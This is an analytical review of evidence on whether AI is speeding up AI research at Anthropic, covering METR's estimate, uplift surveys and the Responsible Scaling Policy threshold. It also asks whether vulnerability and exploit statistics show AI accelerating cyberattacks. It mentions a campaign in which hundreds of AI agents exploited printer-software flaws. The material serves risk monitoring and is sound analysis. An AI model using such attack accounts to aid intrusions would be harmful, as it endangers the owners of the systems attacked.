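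Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more point always means the same improvement. This is correct for any single index. The objection is weaker against the speed-up of 2024, because Epoch's index, the time horizon and the mathematics index have different scales and all three bend upward. A distortion of scale would have to affect each of them at about the same time. The objection has more force against the speed-up at Anthropic, because the published figures come from one index.

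### Work that a computer can't grade

All these measures consist mainly of tasks with a checkable answer. METR's November update included a few tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such tasks, but there is no earlier series from which to tell whether that ability is rising faster than before.

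Companies have begun to measure their models on their own employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap of that size would not affect the growth rate if it stayed constant, for the same reason that a constant error in human task times doesn't. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the pace on everyday research work is slower than the benchmarks suggest. Four months is too short to show whether that pace has risen or fallen.

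## How much of the faster progress is due to AI doing the research?

METR's staff judged that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up at Anthropic, perhaps 80%, and called that figure substantially uncertain. They arrived at it separately from their estimate that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other researchers accept that progress has sped up but attribute a different share of it to AI.

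### What METR concluded

If the 80% is a share of the extra pace, most of Anthropic's progress has other causes. Suppose the company used to gain 10 index points in some period and now gains 19. AI then accounts for about 7 of the 9 extra points, and Anthropic would gain about 12 without it. If the true speed-up is 1.4, METR's figure when it includes all developers, AI accounts for only about 3 extra points.

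*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. Most of AI's share of the faster progress must therefore come from making people faster rather than replacing them.

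Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the faster progress. Compute is the most obvious rival explanation, since a model trained with more of it scores better even if nobody has improved the method. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

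Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the redactions as covering key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Growth accounting would need these estimates of algorithmic progress to calculate AI's share, so outsiders cannot repeat METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than the one it could publish. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

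### The compute that came with the AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts METR's speed-up but argues that less than half of it is due to AI. He starts from Greenblatt's formula for research input, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45.

If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, so under this formula an additional chip adds 1.83 times (3^0.55) as much progress as before. A company that can buy chips at a steady price will therefore keep buying until it has three times as many. Research input then triples, with a factor of 1.83 from AI and 1.64 (3^0.45) from compute. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the rise and compute for 45%.

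Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. He attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI, 36% to compute and the remaining 20% to other causes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, includes these numbers and his checks on them.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays steady. Extra chips cost more when they are scarce, or when a company has to take them from training or from paying customers. Tadepalli calculates that for rising costs to bring the split between AI and compute to 80 to 20, the cost of an additional chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. In that case, a company whose researchers became three times as productive would add only about 40% more compute. The split would also reach 80 to 20 if Anthropic had moved its chips so slowly that it had made less than a third of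 the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that implausible, because he thinks AI companies review their compute allocation every month.

A larger exponent for labor would also raise AI's share of the faster progress. But Barlark reports that Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If spending reflects what each input contributes, as Solow assumed for wages and capital, labor's exponent is below 0.5 and AI's share is even smaller.

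His argument shows that Anthropic had a reason to add experiment compute, but not that it did. Experiment compute was already growing before October 2025, so only faster growth can explain a faster pace. If experiment compute had been tripling every year, it would have had to grow ninefold in a year to keep up with a tripling of researchers' productivity. METR ruled out faster growth of training compute, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's total supply of chips suddenly grew much faster. The company could still have moved chips from other uses to experiments.

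The interviews give some support to Tadepalli. One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Others described trying many more experiments at once, which takes more compute unless each experiment is smaller. METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy more compute, but experiments may also need less of it than his formula implies.

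### Is compute bought because of AI part of AI's effect?

Tadepalli's 44% and 36% add up to METR's 80%. If METR meant the whole difference that AI has made, including any compute that Anthropic added because of it, then Tadepalli and METR are answering different questions and do not disagree about the facts.

The table continues the example in which AI triples researchers' productivity, experiment compute triples in response, and research goes three times as fast. It leaves out all other causes.

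| Question | Pace of research | Share of the gain due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| How much would AI have added if compute had stayed the same? | rises from 1 to 1.83 | 42% |
| How does the gain divide on a logarithmic scale? | rises from 1 to 3 | 55% |
| What would Anthropic lose if it gave up AI today but kept the chips? | falls from 3 to 1.64 | 68% |
| What would have happened if AI had never arrived, and Anthropic had not bought the extra chips? | stays at 1 | 100% |

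The answers differ because the effects of AI and compute multiply. Each contributes more when the other is plentiful, so part of the gain is due to both together.

The last row is the relevant one for judging whether AI started the speed-up, since without AI there would have been no reason to buy the chips. The effect of limiting research compute to slow progress, a policy Tadepalli says his result favors, depends instead on what would happen if the extra chips disappeared. In the example, the pace would fall from 3 to 1.83, which removes 59% of the gain even though AI was the original cause.

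Anthropic might have bought some of the compute anyway. Todd estimated in the spring of 2026 that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, and noted that more revenue means more money for compute. A company with that income would probably buy more chips even if its own researchers never used AI. Compute bought for that reason is a separate cause of the speed-up. It is partly due to AI, because customers pay for Claude, but not to AI doing research. So if Tadepalli's account is right, AI's share of the speed-up by the last row's standard is between 44% and 80%, depending on how much of the compute Anthropic would have bought anyway.

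### Working backward from the speed-up

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace and asks how much faster its researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Better algorithms provide only part of a model's progress, and training compute provides the rest. If s is the share that came from algorithms before the speed-up, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of 1 + 1/s to double the total. With s at two thirds, the factor is 2.5. With s at one half, it is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.
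2. Researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labor, so the uplift must be the square of the factor in the first step. That gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift must keep rising merely to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra's rough guess is that it has to be about 10.

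The third step can add a great deal. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to double every year and each doubling halves the percentage gain from the same research effort. Progress at 2.5 times the old pace then requires an uplift of 6.3 at the start, 10.5 after three months and 18 after six months. These numbers assume experiment compute stays on its old path. If it rose in step with uplift, as Tadepalli supposes, the required uplift would be 2.5 at the start and 4.2 after six months.

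Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the overall pace range widely.

| Estimate | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, as Greenblatt understands its model | about 8 |
| Cotra, at the start | 4 to 9 |
| Cotra, after several months | about 10 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 |

Kwa's figure, from a 2026 METR staff note, is the uplift that doubles research input. It doesn't account for the part of progress that comes from training compute. Greenblatt explains his figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post from spring 2026. He estimates that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms and that the exponent on labor is 0.55. He also finds exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would change his figure from 5.3 to 3.7 and 21, respectively.

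Anthropic said that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Its staff had put that uplift at 4 in a survey, which gives the figure of 40. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this figure, because by his formula an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. He suspects that the survey's 4 did not measure researchers' speed, in which case the 40 has no clear meaning either.

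Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the speed-up, so the resulting figure of 10 is not evidence that it did. The figure can still be compared with independent estimates of uplift. If researchers work only twice as fast as they would without AI, AI cannot have doubled the overall pace unless compute also grew.

### Do Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast?

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff say informally that they get an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the calculated 10. In March, the median answer to Anthropic's own survey was 4. The 12 and the 4 both depend on what people thought they were estimating, and Redwood Research lists four things that "productivity uplift" could mean.

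| Measure | What an employee has to estimate |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times larger the staff would have to be without AI |
| Current work acceleration | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What part of the work AI did, such as the share of code it wrote |

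The formulas of Cotra and Greenblatt require the serial measure, and the other measures can be far larger. A researcher who has AI build five analysis tools in a day might truthfully say that the work would have taken two weeks by hand. But if only one of the tools was worth building, the researcher saved much less than two weeks of useful work. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same uplift.

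Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published neither the survey question nor how long people took to answer it. That spring he guessed that the serial uplift was about 1.55, and he thought well-informed employees were closer to 1.5 than to 4.

In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey on model use. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

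Experiments have found much smaller gains than staff report, though with weaker tools. In a February 2026 update on its trials with open-source programmers, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for new recruits. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment likely missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. It still considers developers' reports of very high gains unreliable.

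METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did not rely on self-reports. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains an existing model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

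The gain of 1.8 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with research done without AI. If Opus 4.6 provided the uplift of 2.4 that the code formula gives for early 2026, and the gain of 1.8 held for all research, Fable 5 would provide an uplift of 4.3. The gain probably doesn't hold that widely, because AI does best on tasks where the result is easy to measure, such as a script's running time.

Greenblatt's formula converts each estimate of uplift into an overall pace:

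overall pace = (2/3)·U^0.55 + 1/3

The last column of the table compares the result with the extra pace of 0.9 that METR measured.

| Estimate of uplift | U | Overall pace | Part of the measured speed-up explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Kwa, July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 49% |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.8 | 85% |
| Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.9 | more than all of it |

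METR's 80% corresponds to an uplift of 3.8, well above what most outsiders believed in the spring and far below what staff now report. Diminishing returns would raise the uplift estimate, and additional experiment compute would lower it.

Recent forecasts by skeptics have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but Anthropic had already estimated a factor of 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its assessment. If METR's measurement is right, either researchers gained more from AI than Greenblatt expected or something else also sped up progress.

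### Did the pace change when the tools did?

The timing of the speed-up is a further test of whether AI caused it, because uplift grew gradually and a speed-up caused by AI should have done the same. The table shows what Greenblatt's formula gives for the uplifts calculated earlier from Anthropic's code.

| Quarter | Uplift from code | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
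| First quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 2.2 |

The average over the four quarters is about 1.6, which would explain roughly two thirds of the measured speed-up. The last quarter's figure is the least reliable, because much of the 45-fold rise in code may have little value.

The public scores that nostalgebraist compared instead show Anthropic's slope doubling suddenly in late 2025 and staying roughly constant since. He suspects the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which had sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier.

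METR's statement that other factors mattered more in late 2025 is partly consistent with this. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, so most of any sudden doubling must have had another cause. For METR's 80% to be right today as well, that other cause must have faded while AI's contribution grew. This could happen, since a new training method yields its largest gains early. But if the total pace has stayed constant since late 2025, the two changes must have cancelled out by coincidence. The data are too noisy to show whether the pace was constant or rising.

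Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview also supports the idea that the causes changed over time. In April the company said that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It also argued that any help would have come from earlier models, not Mythos itself. Greenblatt replied that this should worry people more, because if weaker models already sped up research, stronger ones should speed it up further.

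Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from more research effort. He points out that anyone who doubts AI's role has to attribute more of the speed-up to easier progress, because something must have caused it. If progress did become easier, a given amount of research would also produce more progress in the future than people had assumed.

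He also concludes that the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiment compute limits progress, since more labor has already roughly doubled the pace. This conclusion assumes that compute stayed on its earlier trend. If Anthropic tripled its experiment compute along with its researchers' productivity, as Tadepalli argues, the same speed-up could have occurred even if each was useless without the other.

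If AI is now the main cause of the faster progress, the pace should rise further as stronger models speed up research more, unless diminishing returns offset the gain. If a change of training method caused it, the pace should stay near its present level or fall as the method's easy gains run out.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models judged which work Claude had led. Anthropic published the estimate in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI companies.

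The speed-up depends on more than the share of work that Claude leads. If people no longer spent any time on the 26% that Claude leads, and everything else took as long as before, they would finish the same work in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. The uplift is smaller if nobody would otherwise have done the work that Claude leads, and larger if Claude also speeds up the 74% that people lead. For an overall uplift of 3.8, people would have to finish their 74% in about 26% of the original total time, which is 2.8 times as fast as before.

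In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work, so AI-led research can't have started a speed-up that dates from late 2025. Before the spring of 2026, AI could have contributed only by assisting people.

The share has risen quickly since then. Mowshowitz quotes Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The forecast assumes the remaining work is no harder for AI than the work it already leads, which is unlikely if people hand over the easiest tasks first.

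### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has to make its own judgment about attribution, because its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
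2. It is plausible that AI's automation of research caused this, and not faster growth of compute or other inputs.

The first condition refers to the current or expected pace, while METR's 1.9 is an average since October 2025. If the pace rose steadily from 1.2 to 2.6 over the year, the average would be 1.9 even though the current pace was well above 2. METR's baseline is also an average, covering March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was faster than that average for a sustained part of that period, the policy's ratio would be below METR's.

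The second condition can be read strictly or loosely. If AI alone must supply the doubling, and it accounts for METR's 80% of the extra pace, the total speed-up must reach 2.25x. With Tadepalli's 44%, it must reach about 3.3x. The policy treats faster compute growth as an alternative explanation to AI, but in Tadepalli's account Anthropic adds compute because of AI. However, the condition requires only that AI's role be plausible, and METR's 80% easily meets that standard.

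Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true factor could plausibly be above 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

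In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then.

When METR published its assessment in early November, Anthropic was saying that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because an expectation can satisfy its first condition. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast that progress will reach twice the earlier pace, which can be checked against the scores of Anthropic's next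 models.

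## Do attack and vulnerability figures show AI speeding up cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks leave traces in public records, unlike AI research, which happens inside a few companies. Usually, someone finds a software flaw and reports it, the vendor releases a fix, and a record appears on the public CVE list. Attackers may then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it on systems that lack the fix. Sometimes they find the flaw first and attack before a fix exists. Disclosures accelerated sharply in 2026. The data on attacks show no clear acceleration, but they end in the summer of 2026, before the largest rise in disclosures.

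### Disclosures more than doubled

Lbath and colleagues counted 39,638 new CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Noise can't explain a change of this size. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of records that vendors issued for their own software never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year, but in 2026 it grew 2.8-fold.

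It is much harder to say how much of the rise AI caused. From January to October 2026, 2,290 records credited an AI system with finding the vulnerability, compared with 268 in 2025, but these were only 2.4% to 2.8% of all records in each quarter. If the total would have grown by 30% without AI, there were about 38,000 extra records, and the AI-credited ones could account for only one in 17 of them. AI's true share of the extra records is certainly higher, because most records don't list a tool.

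The AI-credited share also stayed flat while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If AI had caused almost all the growth during 2026, the share should have climbed, unless AI already found most flaws in January or finders stopped mentioning it as it became routine. If neither was the case, other causes contributed to the growth.

Another cause is that some organizations now issue more records. Six issuers produced two thirds of the increase: GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft, Chrome, the Linux kernel project and VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck scaled up its own issuing in the first half of 2026, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Issuing more records raises the total even if nobody finds flaws any faster.

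Other changes in the records fit a role for AI without proving it:

- Vendors' own records grew 2.8-fold, while those from third parties such as bounty programs grew only 1.6-fold, although third parties had been growing faster since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained most from AI so far.
- The number of distinct finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326. People or groups with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits, after their share had fallen every year since 2022, to 51% in 2025. Tools that lower the skill required would have this effect.
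- Between July and October 2026, the monthly number of severe flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times the 2025 level. But outside the Linux kernel, the age of a flaw is known for only 2% to 3% of records.

Rising severity is weaker evidence that AI raised disclosures than the comparison of companies with and without early access to Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The share of records rated Critical or High rose from 46% to 56%, but with a fixed set of issuers it had already risen from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025. Records that credit AI were about as severe as other records from the same issuers, so a higher rating isn't a sign that AI found the flaw.

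### Fixes take as long as before

If AI had overwhelmed vendors with reports, fixes should have slowed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors, gives them 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. None of the sampled advisories credits AI, and their stable median suggests that the surge in AI-assisted reports has not delayed fixes for ordinary ones. The most recent quarter has the highest quarterly median, 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

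A deadline makes this series less sensitive to faster repairs. A vendor that could fix a flaw in 30 days may still take 110 if it has 120, so the median might not change at all. Chrome's records are less affected by this problem. Its median fix time for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026, and reports that credit AI took 16–26 days.

These medians also leave out unfixed reports. Suppose a team fixes the 10 easiest of 20 reports, in a median of 100 days. The next year it receives 200 reports and again fixes the 10 easiest in the same time. The median is still 100 days, but the backlog has grown from 10 to 200. Something like this may be happening in open-source software. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly, or 5%, and 25% of the 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed first. But bulk reports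 went unfixed in earlier years too. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux kernel developers fixed only 26% of the reports from an automated testing program within 90 days.

A released fix protects only the systems that install it. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that in 2025 organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

### Why sources disagree about time to exploit

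The best-known figures on attackers' speed come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that investigates break-ins. Mandiant calculates the mean time to exploit, which is the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives means of 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack in 2025 came an estimated week before the patch on average.

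Lbath and colleagues find no such fall. They use the catalogue of exploited flaws maintained by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. The median time from CVE record to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. VulnCheck reports a median that fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the three series measure different things.

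| Series | Starts at | Ends at | Flaws counted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, mean | Patch | First known attack | Attacked before or after the patch | 63 (2018–19), 5 (2023), about −7 (2025) |
| Lbath and colleagues, median | CVE record | Listing by CISA | Listed within 90 days of the record | 2 to 5 (every year, 2022–2026) |
| VulnCheck, median | CVE record | First evidence of attack | All new cases of exploitation, however old the flaw | 120 (2025), 80 (first half of 2026) |

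The median time from publication to exploitation depends most on which flaws are counted. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly identified as exploited in the first half of 2026, 148 had been public for more than a year, which raises the median. If VulnCheck had counted only the 191 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, the median would have been zero or below, because attackers had used 116 of them on or before the day their records were published.

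Mandiant's mean is negative because it includes zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a patch exists. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google Cloud's security forum, counts 97 zero-days among the 138 exploited flaws from 2023. The mean can therefore fall just because zero-days make up a larger share of the total. Suppose attacks on zero-days always start 20 days before the patch and all other attacks start 60 days after it. If zero-days rise from 50% to 85% of the total, the mean falls from 20 days to −8, although no attacker has become faster at exploiting a flaw after its patch.

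The zero-day count can also rise because investigators get better at spotting them. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* mentions improved detection as a possible reason for the high share of zero-days. Mandiant's mean also falls further if vendors respond more slowly, because the number of days a zero-day is exploited before the patch is the time the vendor took to release one after the first attack.

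A mean is also sensitive to a few very slow attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) uses CISA's catalogue to calculate the mean and median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing. Between 2024 and 2025, the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5 days, while the median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days.

Mandiant's mean had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, which suggests that AI did not cause most of the decline. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) writes that Mandiant does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI and blames most of them on human and systemic failures.

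He also describes a speed-up caused by closer cooperation between criminals. Those who break into a network often hand it over to a second group, and the median time before this happens fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in itself. Someone who looked only at the times might have attributed the change to automation.

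### Attacks that have not happened yet

Attackers always seem to exploit recent flaws quickly, because the slow attacks haven't happened yet. Suppose attackers eventually use five of the flaws published in a given year, after 2, 4, 6, 200 and 300 days. The mean delay is 102 days and the median is 6. Ninety days after publication, only the three fast attacks have happened, and their mean and median are both 4 days. If every year follows this pattern, the newest year will always appear to have by far the shortest mean.

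Lbath and colleagues avoid this by giving every year the same window. They count only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days and use only records with at least 104 days of follow-up. In the example, the median would be 4 days for every year.

But a fixed window hides changes in slow attacks, and can even make a speed-up look like a slowdown. If AI made the two slow attacks in the example four times as fast, they would come after 50 and 75 days and fall inside the window. The median within the window would rise from 4 days to 6, even though the mean of all five delays would fall from 102 days to 27.

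The window can also miss a speed-up in fast attacks, because the yearly median already varies between 2 and 5 days. If attackers halved their time from 4 days to 2 in 2026, the median would still be in the usual range. Lbath and colleagues' flat median therefore rules out a dramatic speed-up for flaws that attackers exploit soon after publication, but not a twofold one. Exploit code didn't become public sooner either, with a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

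VulnCheck groups flaws by the date of the attack, so it doesn't miss slow attacks in this way. But the median age of its attacked flaws falls when the number of flaws grows, even if attackers are no faster. Suppose each half-year brings 100 flaws that attackers will use, 50 in the same half-year and 50 in the next. Half of the flaws attacked in each half-year are then new. If the number of such flaws doubles to 200 in one half-year, attackers use 100 new flaws and 50 old ones, so two thirds are new and the median age falls.

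This probably does not explain much of the fall from 120 days to 80, because the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication barely changed. VulnCheck gives 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and about 200 for the first half of 2026. The share that attackers had used by publication day fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. The drop to 80 days must therefore have come mostly from flaws that attackers first used months or years after publication. AI might help with those, since public patches show attackers where a flaw was, but half a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

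### Why ratios can miss a speed-up

VulnCheck also counts newly exploited flaws. That count rose by 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of CVE records rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited flaws to CVE records had already fallen from 2.7% in the second half of 2023, and it reached 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

A 10% rise in exploited flaws, from about 450 to 495, is too small to distinguish from chance. If attackers took up each flaw independently, two such counts would typically differ by about 31, so a rise of 45 is only 1.5 times the usual variation. But exploitation did grow more slowly than disclosure, because the gap between 10% and 45% is much too large to be chance.

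The ratio can fall even if the danger hasn't, because extra disclosures dilute the share of flaws that attackers use, as they did in Project Glasswing. The ratio for recent flaws will also rise as attackers get to them. And a list of exploited flaws counts each flaw once, whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign in which attackers used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The agents broke into their first system in under four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. The campaign would add at most a few flaws to VulnCheck's total.

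Attackers are about as likely to use flaws found by AI as other flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 AI-found flaws, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.7% and 2.2%. Most of these flaws were recent, so the figure will probably rise.

The catalogues miss many attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against vulnerable computers it runs as decoys. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue, on which Lbath and colleagues' attack times depend. Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who issues CVE records. VulnCheck links the rise in these counts since 2024 to security companies issuing many more records for add-ons to WordPress, the website software.

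### When both sides work faster

A ratio can stay the same even if AI makes attacks far more frequent. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a system's open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and a flaw leaves it when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it for the first time. Attackers succeed more often when more flaws are open.

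Suppose a system has 100 open flaws. Each week 10 new flaws are discovered, defenders patch 9 and attackers exploit 1. If AI makes discovery, patching and attacks four times as fast, 40 new flaws are discovered each week, defenders patch 36 and attackers exploit 4. There are still 100 open flaws, and attackers still exploit 10% of new flaws, so neither number shows that successful attacks have become four times as frequent.

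The numerical example by Yun and colleagues works the same way. When everything speeds up fourfold, the distribution of the number of open flaws doesn't change, but attackers' successes rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If discovery and attacks speed up but patching doesn't, successes rise to 13.23, more than six times the original rate. The example's rates are illustrative, not estimated from real attacks, so these numbers are not forecasts.

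In this model, the time flaws stay open can reveal a speed-up that ratios hide. The average time equals the number of open flaws divided by the number added each week. In the invented example, that is 100/10, or 10 weeks, before AI and 100/40, or 2.5 weeks, afterward. If both sides had become four times as fast, the Zero Day Initiative's median of roughly 100 days should have dropped to about 25, unless vendors simply used the time the deadline allowed. The 2026 data look more like a speed-up in discovery, with repairs taking about as long as before and many reports waiting.

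Cosandal and colleagues show that a symmetrical speed-up can be worse than this. In their model, attackers draw others to an open flaw, so their number grows until defenders patch it. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if defenders both discover flaws and clear the patching queue faster than attackers multiply.

In their example, each attacker attracts new ones at a rate of 0.40 and attackers leave at a rate of 0.25, so the attacker population grows at 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and clear the queue at 0.20, and the average flaw suffers 34 exploits. If both sides' capabilities double, each attacker attracts new ones at 0.80 but attackers still leave at 0.25, so the population grows at 0.55. Defenders now discover flaws at 0.50, slower than the attacker population grows, and the expected number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

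The infinite average comes from rare flaws that defenders take a very long time to discover. It also depends on the number of attackers growing without limit, which is unrealistic. In a variant of the model where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite. But the example still shows a weakness of medians, because the typical flaw could look much as it did before while a few neglected ones caused most of the damage.

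### What AI companies can see

Vulnerability records rarely show whether an attacker used AI, but the companies that run AI models can see some of that use directly. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' security analyses for their evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

The most detailed analysis is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to a standard list of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm.

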